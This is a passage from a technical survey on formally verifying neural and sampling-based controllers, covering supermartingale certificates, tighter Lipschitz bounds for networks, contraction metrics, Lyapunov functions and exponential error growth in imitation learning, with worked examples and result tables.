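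For the random walk, checking the logarithm of the certificate proves the same result as checking the certificate itself, but with far fewer cells. The certificate, 2^(x−1), has a slope of 355 just below x = 10 but only 0.35 near x = 0. A single Lipschitz constant for the whole range must therefore be 355, even near zero, where V falls by only about 0.06 per step. Covering the range from 0 to 10 then takes about 28,000 cells. The logarithm, (x − 1)·ln 2, is a straight line with slope 0.69, and the left-hand side of its condition is 0.13 below U everywhere, so the check takes 52 cells.

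Badings and colleagues give an example with ρ = 99.99% at a grid point where U = 5 throughout the cell. Their figures correspond to K = 20 and τ = 0.001. (The printed example gives the Lipschitz constant of e^U as 20, but it should be 200,000.) With logarithms, the check requires the average of e^U to be below e^(5 − 0.02) ≈ 145.5, slightly less than the current value of 148.4. Without them, it requires an average below 148.4 − 200 = −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function. Raising this limit to 145.5 would require reducing the mesh size τ to 0.0000147, so logarithms allow cells 68 times as wide. Over a region where this ratio holds, they reduce the number of cells by a factor of about 4,600 in two dimensions and about 21 million in four.

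The factor of 68 is roughly 10,000/148, the level required in the unsafe set divided by the value of e^U at that point. It would be close to 10,000 near the initial set and close to 1 next to the unsafe set, where e^U is close to its steepest. Computing a separate Lipschitz constant for V in each part of the state space should achieve much of the same reduction, since the original check needs so much computation mainly because it applies the steepest slope everywhere.

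Logarithms also have a drawback. The condition on U is stricter than requiring that U fall on average, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. In the random walk, U falls by 0.35 per step on average, but only 0.13 of that counts toward the condition. The difference is larger with noisier disturbances.

### A better layer product

K also contains the Lipschitz constants of two neural networks, and the verifier recomputes them whenever training changes the weights. Semidefinite programs would take too long for this, so Badings and colleagues improve the layer product with two formulas. Their example is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

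y = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(−x₁ + x₂).

The 1-norm of a matrix is its largest column sum of absolute values. The hidden layer's matrix [[4, −1], [−1, 1]] has column sums 5 and 2, so its norm is 5. The output layer's matrix (1, 2) has norm 2, so the layer product is 5 × 2 = 10.

This product is computed as if the output multiplied both hidden neurons by 2, although it multiplies the first by only 1. A weighted norm corrects this by counting changes in the first neuron at half weight. The weighted column sums of the hidden layer are then ½·4 + 1·1 = 3 and ½·1 + 1·1 = 1.5, so its norm falls from 5 to 3. The output layer's norm stays at 2, and the product is 6.

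One pass backwards through a deeper network's layers gives the best norm weights. The size of a path from an input to an output is the absolute value of the product of the network weights along it. The resulting bound is the largest total size of the paths from any one input. Here the paths from x₁ have sizes 4 × 1 and 1 × 2, which add up to 6. The ordinary layer product multiplies the largest column sums of successive layers, even if no paths link them. Changing the norm weights has the same effect as rescaling the neurons. Kuang and colleagues found their rescaling by a search, but in the 1-norm the backward pass finds the best one directly.

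Adding up sizes still ignores the fact that the two paths from x₁ have opposite signs. The other formula, which builds on earlier work on averaged activation operators, recovers part of this cancellation. It uses the identity

ReLU(a) = a/2 + |a|/2.

Half of the network is therefore linear, so its matrices can be multiplied before taking the norm. Their product is (1·4 − 2·1, −1·1 + 2·1) = (2, 1), with norm 2. The other half contains absolute values, which have Lipschitz constant 1, so the product of the layer norms bounds its Lipschitz constant. Averaging the bounds for the two halves gives (2 + 10)/2 = 6 with ordinary norms and (2 + 6)/2 = 4 with weighted ones.

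The bound of 4 is exact. Each neuron is either on or off, so there are four possible patterns. In the 1-norm, the Lipschitz constant of a function with one output is the largest absolute entry of its gradient.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Example input | Gradient | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| on | off | (1, 0) | (4, −1) | 4 |
| off | on | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) | 2 |
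| on | on | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2 |

Moving from (1, 0) to (2, 0) raises the output from 4 to 8, so no constant below 4 is valid. The formula gives exactly 4 because the average of 4 − 2 and 4 + 2 is the total of the positive paths alone, and the input (1, 0) switches on only the neuron on the positive path. In larger networks, there may be no input that switches on all the neurons with positive paths and no others, and the bound is then too high.

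For a network with three hidden layers, the size used in most of the experiments, the calculation averages eight terms instead of two. The whole calculation takes 0.2 milliseconds after a one-off compilation.

Badings and colleagues compared their bounds with those of LipBaB, an algorithm that keeps improving its upper bound until it reaches the exact constant. They gave it ten minutes per network. The table shows average constants for the certificate networks trained to prove 99.9999%, and LipBaB's lower bounds. The last column is the new bound divided by the lower bound, so the tightness ratio should be no higher than this.

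| Test system | New bound | LipBaB, first result | LipBaB, final result | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 84 | 177 | 106 | 15 | 5.5 |
| Linear system, harder layout | 545 | 777 | 421 | 92 | 5.9 |
| Pendulum | 120 | 127 | 81 | 67 | 1.8 |
| Collision avoidance | 65 | 77 | 53 | 41 | 1.6 |

LipBaB's first result took half a second and was on average 40% higher than the new bound across all the networks tested. LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to improve on the new bound. A run of the verifier takes about 20 seconds and a typical problem needs three to ten runs, so waiting for LipBaB could take more time than a coarser grid would save.

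A certificate that climbs evenly from the initial set to the unsafe set would have a constant of 46, the theoretical minimum. The pendulum's lower bound is 67, so the trained network is at least about 1.5 times as steep as this climb alone requires. The high constant therefore comes partly from training and partly from slack in the bound.

### Results in two dimensions

A learner and a verifier produce the certificate and the controller in a loop. The learner trains both networks to meet the conditions at sampled states, and the verifier checks the conditions on the grid. If a condition fails at the grid point itself, a finer grid cannot help, so the verifier returns the state to the learner as a counterexample. If the condition fails only because of the margin Kτ, the verifier splits only that cell.

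The tests compared four versions of the verifier, with and without each of the two improvements. The baseline uses neither and is close to Žikelić and colleagues' check. For each version, the table gives the highest probability verified within 30 minutes in at least eight of ten runs, with the average time in brackets.

| Test system | Baseline | Tighter Lipschitz bounds only | Logarithms only | Both |
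|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.99% (545 s) | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99% (668 s) | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 90% (191 s) | 99.9999% (218 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 99% (391 s) | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |

On the pendulum, the baseline reached only the 80% level, where it took 721 seconds and the combined method took 77. Logarithms account for most of the improvement at high probabilities, as expected from the lower bounds on L_V. The tighter Lipschitz bounds mattered most for the harder layout, where neither improvement alone was enough to exceed 99%.

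The baseline's results partly reflect the time limit. Žikelić and colleagues verified 92.1% on a pendulum with their own implementation and a three-hour limit. The percentages also depend on the model, which for every test system has known equations and a bounded disturbance with a triangular distribution. A failure probability of one in a million is meaningful only if the real disturbances follow the model to that precision.

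The method depends on training the controller along with the certificate. When Žikelić and colleagues kept a briefly trained controller fixed and trained only the certificate, verification failed on all three of their systems. Training both gave 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but verification still failed on the pendulum. A successful run therefore certifies the adjusted controller, which may differ from the one the engineer started with.

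Training can also target small Lipschitz constants directly. Žikelić and colleagues, and later *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), penalise a layer product above a chosen threshold so that the verifier can use wider cells. Badings and colleagues found that their method no longer needed this penalty in the main loop, and that too low a threshold could stop the training from converging. They kept a penalty in the controller's initial training, except in a separate test that used controllers from four standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In that test they could still verify 99.9999% in most cases, but no single choice of training settings worked for every system.

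### The number of cells

Let m be the margin at a grid point, meaning how far the average after one step lies below the lowest value in the cell. The check succeeds if τ is below m/K. In d dimensions, a cell whose points all lie within τ of its centre in the 1-norm is a cube with sides of length 2τ/d. A uniform grid over a state space of width W in every direction therefore needs about

(d·K·W/(2m))^d

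cells. For a given number of dimensions, the count grows as (KW/m)^d. Splitting only the cells that fail reduces the total, but each region that needs a fine mesh still follows the same law.

The formula implies that, without logarithms, raising ρ from 80% to 99.9999% multiplies the smallest possible L_V by 250,000. If the margin stayed the same, a two-dimensional grid would need about 60 billion times as many cells. The smallest possible constant for U rises by a factor of only 8.6, which corresponds to 74 times as many cells.

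Slack in the Lipschitz constants also increases the number of cells. For the pendulum at 99.9999%, replacing the bounds for both networks with LipBaB's lower bounds would reduce K by a factor of about 2.3, which is roughly the most that perfect estimates of the two constants could achieve. In two dimensions, this would reduce the number of cells by a factor of 5.5. The same slack would multiply the number of cells by 30 in four dimensions and by 28,000 in twelve, the usual number for a full drone model. But a twelve-dimensional grid would be infeasible even without the slack, since just ten cells per dimension make a trillion cells.

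Badings and colleagues reached this limit in their experiments with three- and four-dimensional systems. They used coarser starting grids in higher dimensions, with mesh sizes of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06 for two, three and four dimensions. The number of starting cells still rose from about 20,000 for the pendulum to 420,000 for the three-dimensional systems and more than a million for a four-dimensional drone.

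In three dimensions, the combined method verified a probability of 99.9999% for a triple integrator, an enlarged version of the linear system, in about 450 seconds. For a robot moving in a plane, it verified 99.99% in 400 seconds but failed at 99.9999%. The other three versions of the verifier failed on this robot at every level tried, starting from 80%. For the drone, the combined method verified probabilities up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs and with smaller networks.

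Finding a good certificate is a separate problem from checking it. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can produce one as a by-product. A value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state, with rewards t steps away multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. Suppose the controller is certain to satisfy the specification and reaches the rewarded states within a bounded expected time. With a suitable reward of 0 or 1, subtracting the value function from its largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), then gives a supermartingale that certifies the specification. The theorem covers continuous state spaces, but the experiments used a small grid world with finitely many states, where a computer can check every state exactly.

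On a continuous state space, such a certificate could have a very small margin. The proof guarantees an average decrease of (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step in the region where the certificate must strictly decrease. Here H is an upper bound on the expected time to reach a rewarded state. For γ = 0.99 and H = 500, the guaranteed decrease is 0.000066, while the certificate's values can range up to 100. If the actual margin were close to this guarantee, a Lipschitz-based grid would need extremely small cells even in two dimensions. Verifiers that bound the decrease over whole boxes of states don't need a uniform grid, and researchers have applied them to Lyapunov functions.

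## Contraction and Lyapunov certificates

Bounds that multiply Lipschitz constants across time steps usually grow with the horizon, even when the closed loop is stable. A contraction metric gives a bound that decays instead, and a single proof covers every horizon. But the proof must show that an inequality holds at every state in a region, including states that no trajectory of interest visits.

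### A bound that decays

A contraction metric is a way of measuring small deviations that can vary from state to state. It assigns each state x a symmetric matrix M(x) with positive eigenvalues, and the squared length of a deviation z at x is zᵀM(x)z. Let A be the Jacobian of the closed loop and Ṁ the rate at which M changes as the state moves. The squared length then changes at the rate zᵀ(MA + AᵀM + Ṁ)z. If the contraction matrix

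MA + AᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region, every deviation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct) in the metric. If the eigenvalues of M always lie between a and b, converting back to Euclidean length gives

‖z(t)‖ ≤ √(b/a) · e^(−ct) · ‖z(0)‖.

When M is constant, this is the change of coordinates used earlier for linear systems, and the condition is that the matrix measure in the new coordinates never exceeds −c.

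Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, tests metrics on the system x₁' = −x₁, x₂' = −x₂ + x₁², with both variables between −2 and 2. Because this system can be solved by hand, the table can compare the bounds with the true growth factor for small deviations from the trajectory that starts at (2, 0).

| Bound | Exponential rate | Constant | Factor at t = 10 | Tightness ratio |
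|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gronwall | 4.24 | 1 | 2.5 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Euclidean matrix measure | 1 | 1 | 22,026 | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| Constant metric, diagonal entries 12 and 1 | −0.4 | 3.5 | 0.063 | 330 |
| Constant metric, diagonal entries 400 and 1 | −0.9 | 20 | 0.0025 | 13 |
| True value | – | – | 0.00019 | 1 |

The matrix measure is positive only where |x₁| exceeds 1, and this trajectory leaves that part of the box after 0.7 units of time. Local growth rates along the trajectory would give a bound of 0.00034, which is tighter than the bound from either metric but applies only near that trajectory.

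The inequality alone covers only infinitesimal deviations. To bound the distance between two trajectories, Preciado joins their starting points by a path and follows every point of the path as it moves. The whole path, not just its endpoints, has to stay in the region where the inequality holds. A convex region that no trajectory leaves is enough to ensure this, but a trajectory can leave the box in the example, because x₂ is increasing at a rate of 2 at (2, 2).

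### Testing a neural controller box by box

Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trains a neural controller and a neural metric together and checks the inequality on boxes of states. For each box, the method works as follows:

1. Interval arithmetic gives the range of every neuron's input, and so the range of every activation's slope.
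2. Multiplying the weight matrices by these slope ranges, layer by layer, gives a range for each entry of the network's Jacobian.
3. Combining these with ranges for the plant and the metric gives a range for each entry of the contraction matrix.
4. A matrix G collects the worst cases. Its diagonal entries are the upper ends of the ranges, and its other entries are the largest absolute values in theirs.

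If G has no positive eigenvalue, the inequality holds throughout the box, because the contraction matrix C satisfies vᵀCv ≤ |v|ᵀG|v| for any vector v, where |v| is the vector of absolute values of v's entries. The test therefore replaces infinitely many matrix inequalities with one eigenvalue calculation.

Unlike a sum of norms, a sum of intervals keeps the signs, so the bound accounts for a controller that opposes the plant's growth. It can still lose some cancellation. Suppose the plant's slope is 2 + s and the controller's is −3 − s, with s between −1 and 1. The sum is always −1, but adding the ranges 1 to 3 and −4 to −2 gives −3 to 1. Smaller boxes reduce this error, so Davydov proposes splitting each failing box in half along every axis, which gives 2^n smaller boxes in n dimensions.

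Cutting boxes into smaller ones can't remove the loss from taking absolute values. A constant 3 × 3 matrix with −1 on the diagonal and −0.6 everywhere else satisfies the inequality, because its largest eigenvalue is −0.4. But making the off-diagonal entries positive raises the largest eigenvalue to 0.2, so the test fails on every box, however small. This loss cannot occur in two dimensions, because the eigenvalues of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix don't depend on the sign of its off-diagonal entry. Davydov's only experiment has two state variables, so it doesn't measure how much the absolute values lose in larger systems.

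In the experiment, the controller balances an inverted pendulum. The controller has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the metric network has two of 32. Training minimises the sum of the positive eigenvalues of G over all boxes, so a loss of zero is already a proof. Training started with a tiny region divided into 16 × 16 boxes, enlarged the region whenever the loss reached zero, and used a finer partition if the loss stayed above zero for 2,000 epochs. After 20,000 epochs, the certified region extended 160° either side of upright and to angular velocities of 5.33 radians per second. Davydov gives no running times.

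The derivation sets c to zero for simplicity, so it proves only that distances in the metric never grow, although the same test works for a positive c. Trajectories can also leave the certified box. At its right-hand edge, any positive angular velocity carries the pendulum out, whatever the controller does. Bounding the distance between trajectories would require a smaller region inside the box that no trajectory leaves.

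### Valid metrics that a grid rejects

Preciado studies systems with no free control input, such as a loop whose controller is already fixed. For polynomial systems and metrics, the program computes the Lipschitz constant of the test directly from the coefficients. It expands each derivative around the centre of a small box and adds up the largest absolute values that the terms can take there. The grid check then works as it did for supermartingales. At every grid point, the largest eigenvalue of the contraction matrix, divided by the trace of M, must be below −Lτ, where L is this Lipschitz constant and τ is the mesh size.

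A metric can satisfy the contraction inequality everywhere and still fail this test. On the two-state example, a grid of 121 × 121 points with a typical L of about 9 requires a margin of 0.2, but the training margin was only 0.05. In 19 of 20 runs, training stalled without a certificate. Raising the training margin to match the grid's requirement made all 20 runs diverge, because the metrics that met the larger margin were steeper, which raised L and therefore the required margin again. In one run, L grew by a factor of almost ten million. On a grid of 2001 × 2001 points, the same procedure certified 19 of 20 runs.

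Neural metrics needed even finer grids. Their median L was 413, compared with 8.59 for polynomial metrics. On Preciado's grid of 8001 × 8001 points, 13 of 20 runs succeeded, but only one of those 13 metrics also passed on the 2001 × 2001 grid. The neural networks had different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network. The system doesn't need a learned metric, since the constant metric with entries 12 and 1 proves the required rate of 0.4.

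Replacing the grid with adaptive boxes removes the need for a Lipschitz constant. Preciado bounds each polynomial entry on a box by its coefficients in a suitable basis and splits only the boxes that fail. For one fixed metric, this took 0.116 seconds with 121 boxes, while the grid check took 3.19 seconds with four million points. On a three-state system, the adaptive method certified 11 of 20 runs, with a median of about 10,000 boxes.

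A model of two connected power generators was harder to certify. All 20 neural metrics passed with both state variables within 0.25 of equilibrium, but none passed when the limit was 0.5 or 0.75. Allowing eight times as many boxes certified two metrics at 0.5, so the original cap on boxes had caused some valid metrics to fail. Preciado also used an energy function to find a region inside the ±0.25 box that no trajectory leaves. The certificate guarantees convergence at the proven rate only in this region, which covers a little over 40% of the box.

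### A tight rate and a loose floor

With disturbances, the bound has a decaying part and a constant part, called the floor. In *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions*, Yoon and Kim (2026) calculated both for model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which uses random sampling instead of a neural network. At each step, MPPI simulates many random input sequences and averages their first inputs, giving more weight to sequences with lower cost. Yoon and Kim treat MPPI as an approximation of an ideal controller that would find the best sequence exactly.

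The test system is a damped pendulum hanging downwards, simulated for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. The certified decay factor is 0.936 per step, while the ideal controller achieved 0.854 without noise. Under the sampling controller, the measured factor fell towards 0.936 as the number of samples increased. The average distance from equilibrium levelled off at 0.2 to 0.4, while the certified floor is of order 100.

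This gap comes from two factors, which can be computed from the published constants. They multiply each error that enters the state in one step before it contributes to the floor. Converting between the metric and Euclidean length gives a factor of √19.5 ≈ 4.4, and summing errors that shrink by a factor of 0.936 per step gives 1/(1 − 0.936) ≈ 15.6. Their product is about 69.

| Source of error | Size in one step | Contribution to the floor |
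|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| Difference between MPPI and the ideal controller, with unlimited samples | 0.115 | 7.9 |
| Steps on which sampling fails to meet its error bound | 2.3 | about 160 |

The last row dominates. At each step, sampling may miss its error bound with a probability of up to 5%, and the proof then assumes the worst possible next state. The square of that state's distance from equilibrium is at most three times the sum of a term for the current state (about 34), a term for the input at its limit (about 2), and a negligible noise term. Most of the total comes from assuming that the pendulum is at the most distant state in the region whenever sampling fails. The input term, which Yoon and Kim blame along with the use of global Lipschitz constants, is minor here.

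The proof then multiplies this distance by 0.22, the square root of the failure probability. Multiplying by the probability itself, 0.05, would also be valid because the input is bounded and the noise is independent of the sampling. Doing so and adding the distances directly would reduce the contribution from 160 to about 25.

The floor gives no information because it is 40 times the greatest distance from equilibrium that any run covered by the bound can reach. The bound covers only runs that stay within a chosen region, which 90% of runs did. The cost function is at least 20 times the squared distance from equilibrium and is at most about 320 in that region, so no state there is more than about 4 from equilibrium.

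The decay factor avoids most of these losses because it describes the ideal loop in the metric's own coordinates, where no conversion is needed and rare failures don't occur. It would also include any part of the sampling error that grows with distance from equilibrium, but Yoon and Kim estimated that part as roughly zero. Small differences in the factor still compound, so after 40 steps a factor of 0.936 leaves 7% of the initial deviation, while 0.854 leaves 0.2%. For pendulums with weaker damping or a less even metric, the certified factor exceeded 1, so the theorem gave no guarantee.

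### Lyapunov functions and the shape of the certified region

A Lyapunov function V compares a trajectory with the equilibrium instead of with other trajectories. It also provides a region that trajectories cannot leave, which contraction proofs have to find separately. Suppose V decreases at every step from any state in a region X, and let c be below the value of V at every state outside X that the loop could reach from X in one step. A trajectory that starts in X with V below c can never leave X, because leaving would increase V.

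Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, build V from a network G whose stretching has limits in both directions:

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², with μ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ ν‖x − y‖.

V is positive away from the equilibrium by construction, so only its decrease needs to be verified. The method divides the state space into cells and uses a mixed-integer program to search each cell for a violation. The program represents the networks exactly and bounds the plant dynamics with linear functions above and below. The search skips a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, so it proves convergence only to a small set around that point.

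They then fixed μ at 0.5 and varied ν for an inverted pendulum.

| Ratio ν/μ | Half-width of the verified square | Certified area | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 1,511 | 48% |
| 4 | 23 | 558 | 26% |
| 8 | 26 | 494 | 18% |
| 16 | 27 | 464 | 16% |
| 32 | 22 | 232 | 12% |

The square in which V provably decreases changed little, so the smaller areas come mostly from the shape of V. The set where V is below c contains a circle of radius √(2c)/ν and lies inside one of radius √(2c)/μ. The set is therefore fairly round when the ratio is low, and a round set fills more of a square than a long, thin one. The evidence is only one training run per ratio. For a vehicle following a circular path, the lowest ratio again gave the largest area, 27.1, but the other areas did not fall steadily as the ratio rose: 19.5, 12.8, 17.7 and 18.8.

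A ratio that is too low can rule out every valid V. If V falls along a trajectory, the limits on G imply that ‖x(k)‖ ≤ (ν/μ)‖x(0)‖ at every later step. The ratio must therefore be at least as large as the loop's peak transient growth, as the condition number of a metric had to be in the linear examples. No V with a ratio of 2 could certify the earlier loop, whose growth peaks at 3.91. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also warn that strict limits make the network less able to represent a suitable function. The pendulum needed three rounds of training and verification at a ratio of 2, but only one at the higher ratios.

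More flexible functions were not always better. With a ratio of 4, the network's average certified area for the pendulum was 821, compared with 324 for a simple quadratic function. For the vehicle, the quadratic function did better, with 56 against the network's 24.

### Using second and third derivatives

A grid check based on a Lipschitz constant assumes that the function falls at its steepest rate in every direction from each sample point. Measuring the slope at the point removes most of this pessimism, but the proof then needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive such limits for networks whose layers have Lipschitz constants of at most 1. Let Φ be a function that must stay above zero on a box with centre m, and let v list the box's half-widths. They use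 three lower bounds:

- With a Lipschitz constant K, Φ is at least Φ(m) − K‖v‖.
- With a limit H on the second derivatives, Φ is at least Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|·v − ½H‖v‖², where |∇Φ(m)| lists the absolute slopes at the centre.
- With a limit on the third derivatives, the second derivatives at the centre replace H, and the remaining error shrinks with the cube of the box's width.

For example, the function Φ(x) = x² + 0.001 has K = 2 and H = 2 on the range from −1 to 1. Near zero, the first bound requires a half-width of at most about 0.0005, so a uniform grid needs about 2,000 cells. With the second bound, 45 cells are enough, because the slope near zero is small and the quadratic term shrinks quickly as the cells get smaller.

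In n dimensions, the worst-case number of boxes for a tolerance δ grows as (K/δ)^n with the first bound and as (H/δ)^(n/2) with the second. Halving the exponent helps a great deal, but the number still grows exponentially with n. The second and third bounds also require smooth activations such as tanh. The controllers use ReLU and have input limits, so the test for whether V decreases isn't smooth, and Wei and colleagues had to derive a special bound for it.

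The table gives average times for verifying the decrease with a two-layer certificate network. It compares the paper's method with dReal, a solver that uses only ranges of values, and with α,β-CROWN.

| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN | New method, processor | New method, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 989 s, or over 1 h | 4.4 s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 h | numerical failure | 89 s | 13 s |
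| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | numerical failure | 1.9 h | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | internal error | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

Lowering the network's Lipschitz limit from 1 to 0.5 cut the GPU time for the arm from 9.5 to 5.1 hours, but this may not be a real gain. Multiplying a Lyapunov function by 0.5 halves its Lipschitz constant and leaves the certified region unchanged, but it also halves the margin by which the function decreases. With a fixed absolute tolerance, the check becomes faster because it is less precise relative to the function's values. Wei and colleagues add that a much lower limit makes training harder, because the function becomes so flat that its gradients nearly vanish.

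## Imitation learning where errors grow exponentially

In most of the loops examined so far, trajectories stayed close together while the bound on their separation grew. In others, such as the scalar system that attains the Gronwall bound, the separation itself grows exponentially, so any valid bound must too. Imitation learning, which trains a controller to copy an expert's recorded actions, can produce such loops even when the plant and the expert are both stable.

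### A lower bound on imitation error

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They consider a discrete-time plant with continuous states and inputs, where the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially. The learner sees only recordings of a smooth, deterministic expert, so it can't ask what the expert would do in other states or practise on the plant.

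Their result is a lower bound on the error, unlike the upper bounds on deviation discussed so far. For some problems of this kind, every smooth, deterministic learned policy makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The result covers behaviour cloning, which fits the recorded actions directly, and offline reinforcement learning, which also uses recorded rewards. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that imitation fails on every plant.

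The idea is that two plants can look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections elsewhere. Here is a made-up example with two states:

x₁⁺ = 0.75x₂, x₂⁺ = −0.75x₁ + d·x₂ + u,

where d is 1.5 in one plant and −1.5 in the other. Both plants are stable without any input, since their eigenvalues are 0.75 and −0.75 respectively, each repeated. The expert knows d and applies u = 0.75x₁ − d·x₂, which brings any state to zero in two steps.

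Suppose every demonstration starts with x₂ = 0. The expert then applies 0.75x₁, and the state goes to zero and stays there. The recordings are the same for both plants and contain no information about how to react to x₂. A smooth policy that fits them is approximately u = 0.75x₁ + v·x₂ near the demonstrated states, for some v that the learner has to guess.

Now let the policy's first action be wrong by a small amount ε, which makes x₂ = ε. From then on,

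x₂⁺ = (d + v)·x₂.

The growth factor is v + 1.5 in one plant and v − 1.5 in the other, and for any v at least one of these has absolute value 1.5 or more. In that plant, the error grows to at least 3,300ε after twenty steps if the linear approximation still holds. More demonstrations of the same kind would reduce ε but not the growth factor.

This also limits the thresholds for imitating predictive control. They guarantee convergence if the imitation error has a small enough Lipschitz constant, but no number of demonstrations like these determines that constant.

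According to Simchowitz and colleagues, a policy can avoid exponential error growth if it is non-smooth, uses more than the current state, or adds randomness that depends strongly on the state. In the example, a policy could apply 0.75x₁ when x₂ is exactly zero and do nothing otherwise. Because the plant itself is stable, the error then peaks at 1.7ε and falls to 0.07ε after twenty steps. Playing back the expert's whole sequence of actions without looking at the state has the same effect. In a milder version, which robotics researchers call action chunking, the policy commits to several actions at a time. In experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, such policies had an advantage over simpler ones. Both remedies in the example require a stable plant, because in an unstable one the error would grow while the policy did nothing to correct it.

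The other way out is to use demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out. A single recording with x₂ ≠ 0 would reveal d here.

### Lyapunov exponents and chaotic controllers

The standard measure of real exponential growth is the largest Lyapunov exponent,

λ = limit of (1/t)·ln‖Φ(t, 0)‖ as t grows,

where Φ is the state-transition matrix along one trajectory. It is the long-run average growth rate of a small deviation, and in discrete time t counts steps. In the plant above with the factor 1.5, λ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 per step. The oscillator solved by hand had a Lipschitz constant of 3 but has an exponent of 0. The exponent can never exceed a Lipschitz constant that holds along the trajectory, so Gronwall's inequality gives an upper limit on it.

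A system is chaotic if its exponent is positive but its trajectories stay within a bounded region, so deviations must eventually stop growing. The Lorenz system has an exponent of about 0.9 per second with the usual parameters. At that rate, a deviation of 0.02 would reach about 160 after ten seconds, several times the size of the region the system occupies. A bound that grows at exactly the true rate is therefore tight at first and loose once the deviation is as large as the region allows.

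Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponent to controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). In deterministic simulated control tasks, they found that trained controllers can be chaotic, meaning that one small change to the state alters the whole later trajectory. Some of these chaotic controllers still earn steady rewards. They also added a penalty on the exponent to Dreamer V3, an algorithm that trains its controller inside a learned model of the environment. This made the motion less chaotic and the controllers more resistant to sensor noise.

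An exponent is slow to estimate because it describes behaviour over a long run. Several methods from 2026 instead train on derivatives, which describe how a small change at a single state affects a network's output.

### Teaching a policy the expert's derivatives

Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, train a policy to match how the expert's action changes as well as the action itself. Along a trajectory, the policy's output changes at the rate ∇π(s)·s', where ∇π is the policy's Jacobian and s' is the velocity of the state. Differences between successive recorded states and actions supply s' and the expert's rate a'. The training loss for a deterministic policy becomes

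‖π(s) − a‖² + ‖∇π(s)·s' − a'‖².

The second term needs only the product of the Jacobian with one vector, so it adds little computation. In one test, it raised the training time from 28.5 to 33 minutes.

Their analysis starts from the policy error e(s) = π(s) − π*(s), where π* is the expert. If the Jacobian of e has norm at most L_e between the expert's state s* and the learner's state s, then

‖e(s)‖ ≤ ‖e(s*)‖ + L_e‖s − s*‖.

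The first term is the error on the expert's own path, and the second is the extra error from having drifted off it. Substituting this into the equation for the drift and applying Gronwall's inequality gives

‖s(t) − s*(t)‖ ≤ (L_a/β)(e^(βt) − 1) · max‖e(s*)‖, with β = L_s + L_a·L_π* + L_a·L_e.

Here L_s and L_a are the plant's Lipschitz constants in the state and the action, and L_π* is the expert policy's Lipschitz constant. The error's Jacobian therefore appears in the exponent, while the error itself only multiplies the result.

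The bound has the usual slack, because β adds the plant's and the expert's constants even when the expert cancels the plant's growth. For example, if the plant is x' = x + u, the expert is u = −2x, and the imitator's action is wrong by a constant ε, the true drift never exceeds ε. The bound has β = 3 and gives 1.1 million ε after five seconds. If we instead use the matrix measure of the expert's closed loop, which is −1, the rate becomes L_e − 1 and the drift stays below ε/(1 − L_e) whenever L_e is below 1. This form shows why matching derivatives could matter, since the imitator keeps the expert's stability when L_e is small but can lose it when L_e is large.

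However, the added loss term doesn't control L_e. It matches derivatives only in the direction the expert was moving, and Cheng and colleagues use it to limit the error on the expert's path, not the exponent. In the two-plant example, it would supervise the response to x₁ and leave v unknown. The trained policy would still be smooth and deterministic, so the lower bound would still apply.

The experiments nevertheless show large gains when data are scarce. The table gives scores for imitating an expert at simulated walking and running tasks from 10,000 recorded steps. A score of 100 is roughly expert level. A Gaussian policy adds random noise to its action, and a flow policy turns random noise into an action through many small steps.

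| Task | Deterministic policy | Gaussian policy | Flow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 21.5 → 67.3 | 57.5 → 93.1 | 72.2 → 97.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.4 → 5.7 | 2.8 → 16.2 | 11.4 → 17.9 |
| Walker2d | 26.7 → 91.1 | 46.4 → 91.6 | 89.8 → 91.5 |

Without the derivative term, the deterministic policy did worst on every task and the flow policy did best. That fits the pattern Simchowitz and colleagues describe, although the policies also differ in other ways. With the full datasets and offline reinforcement learning, many of the gains were only a point or two.

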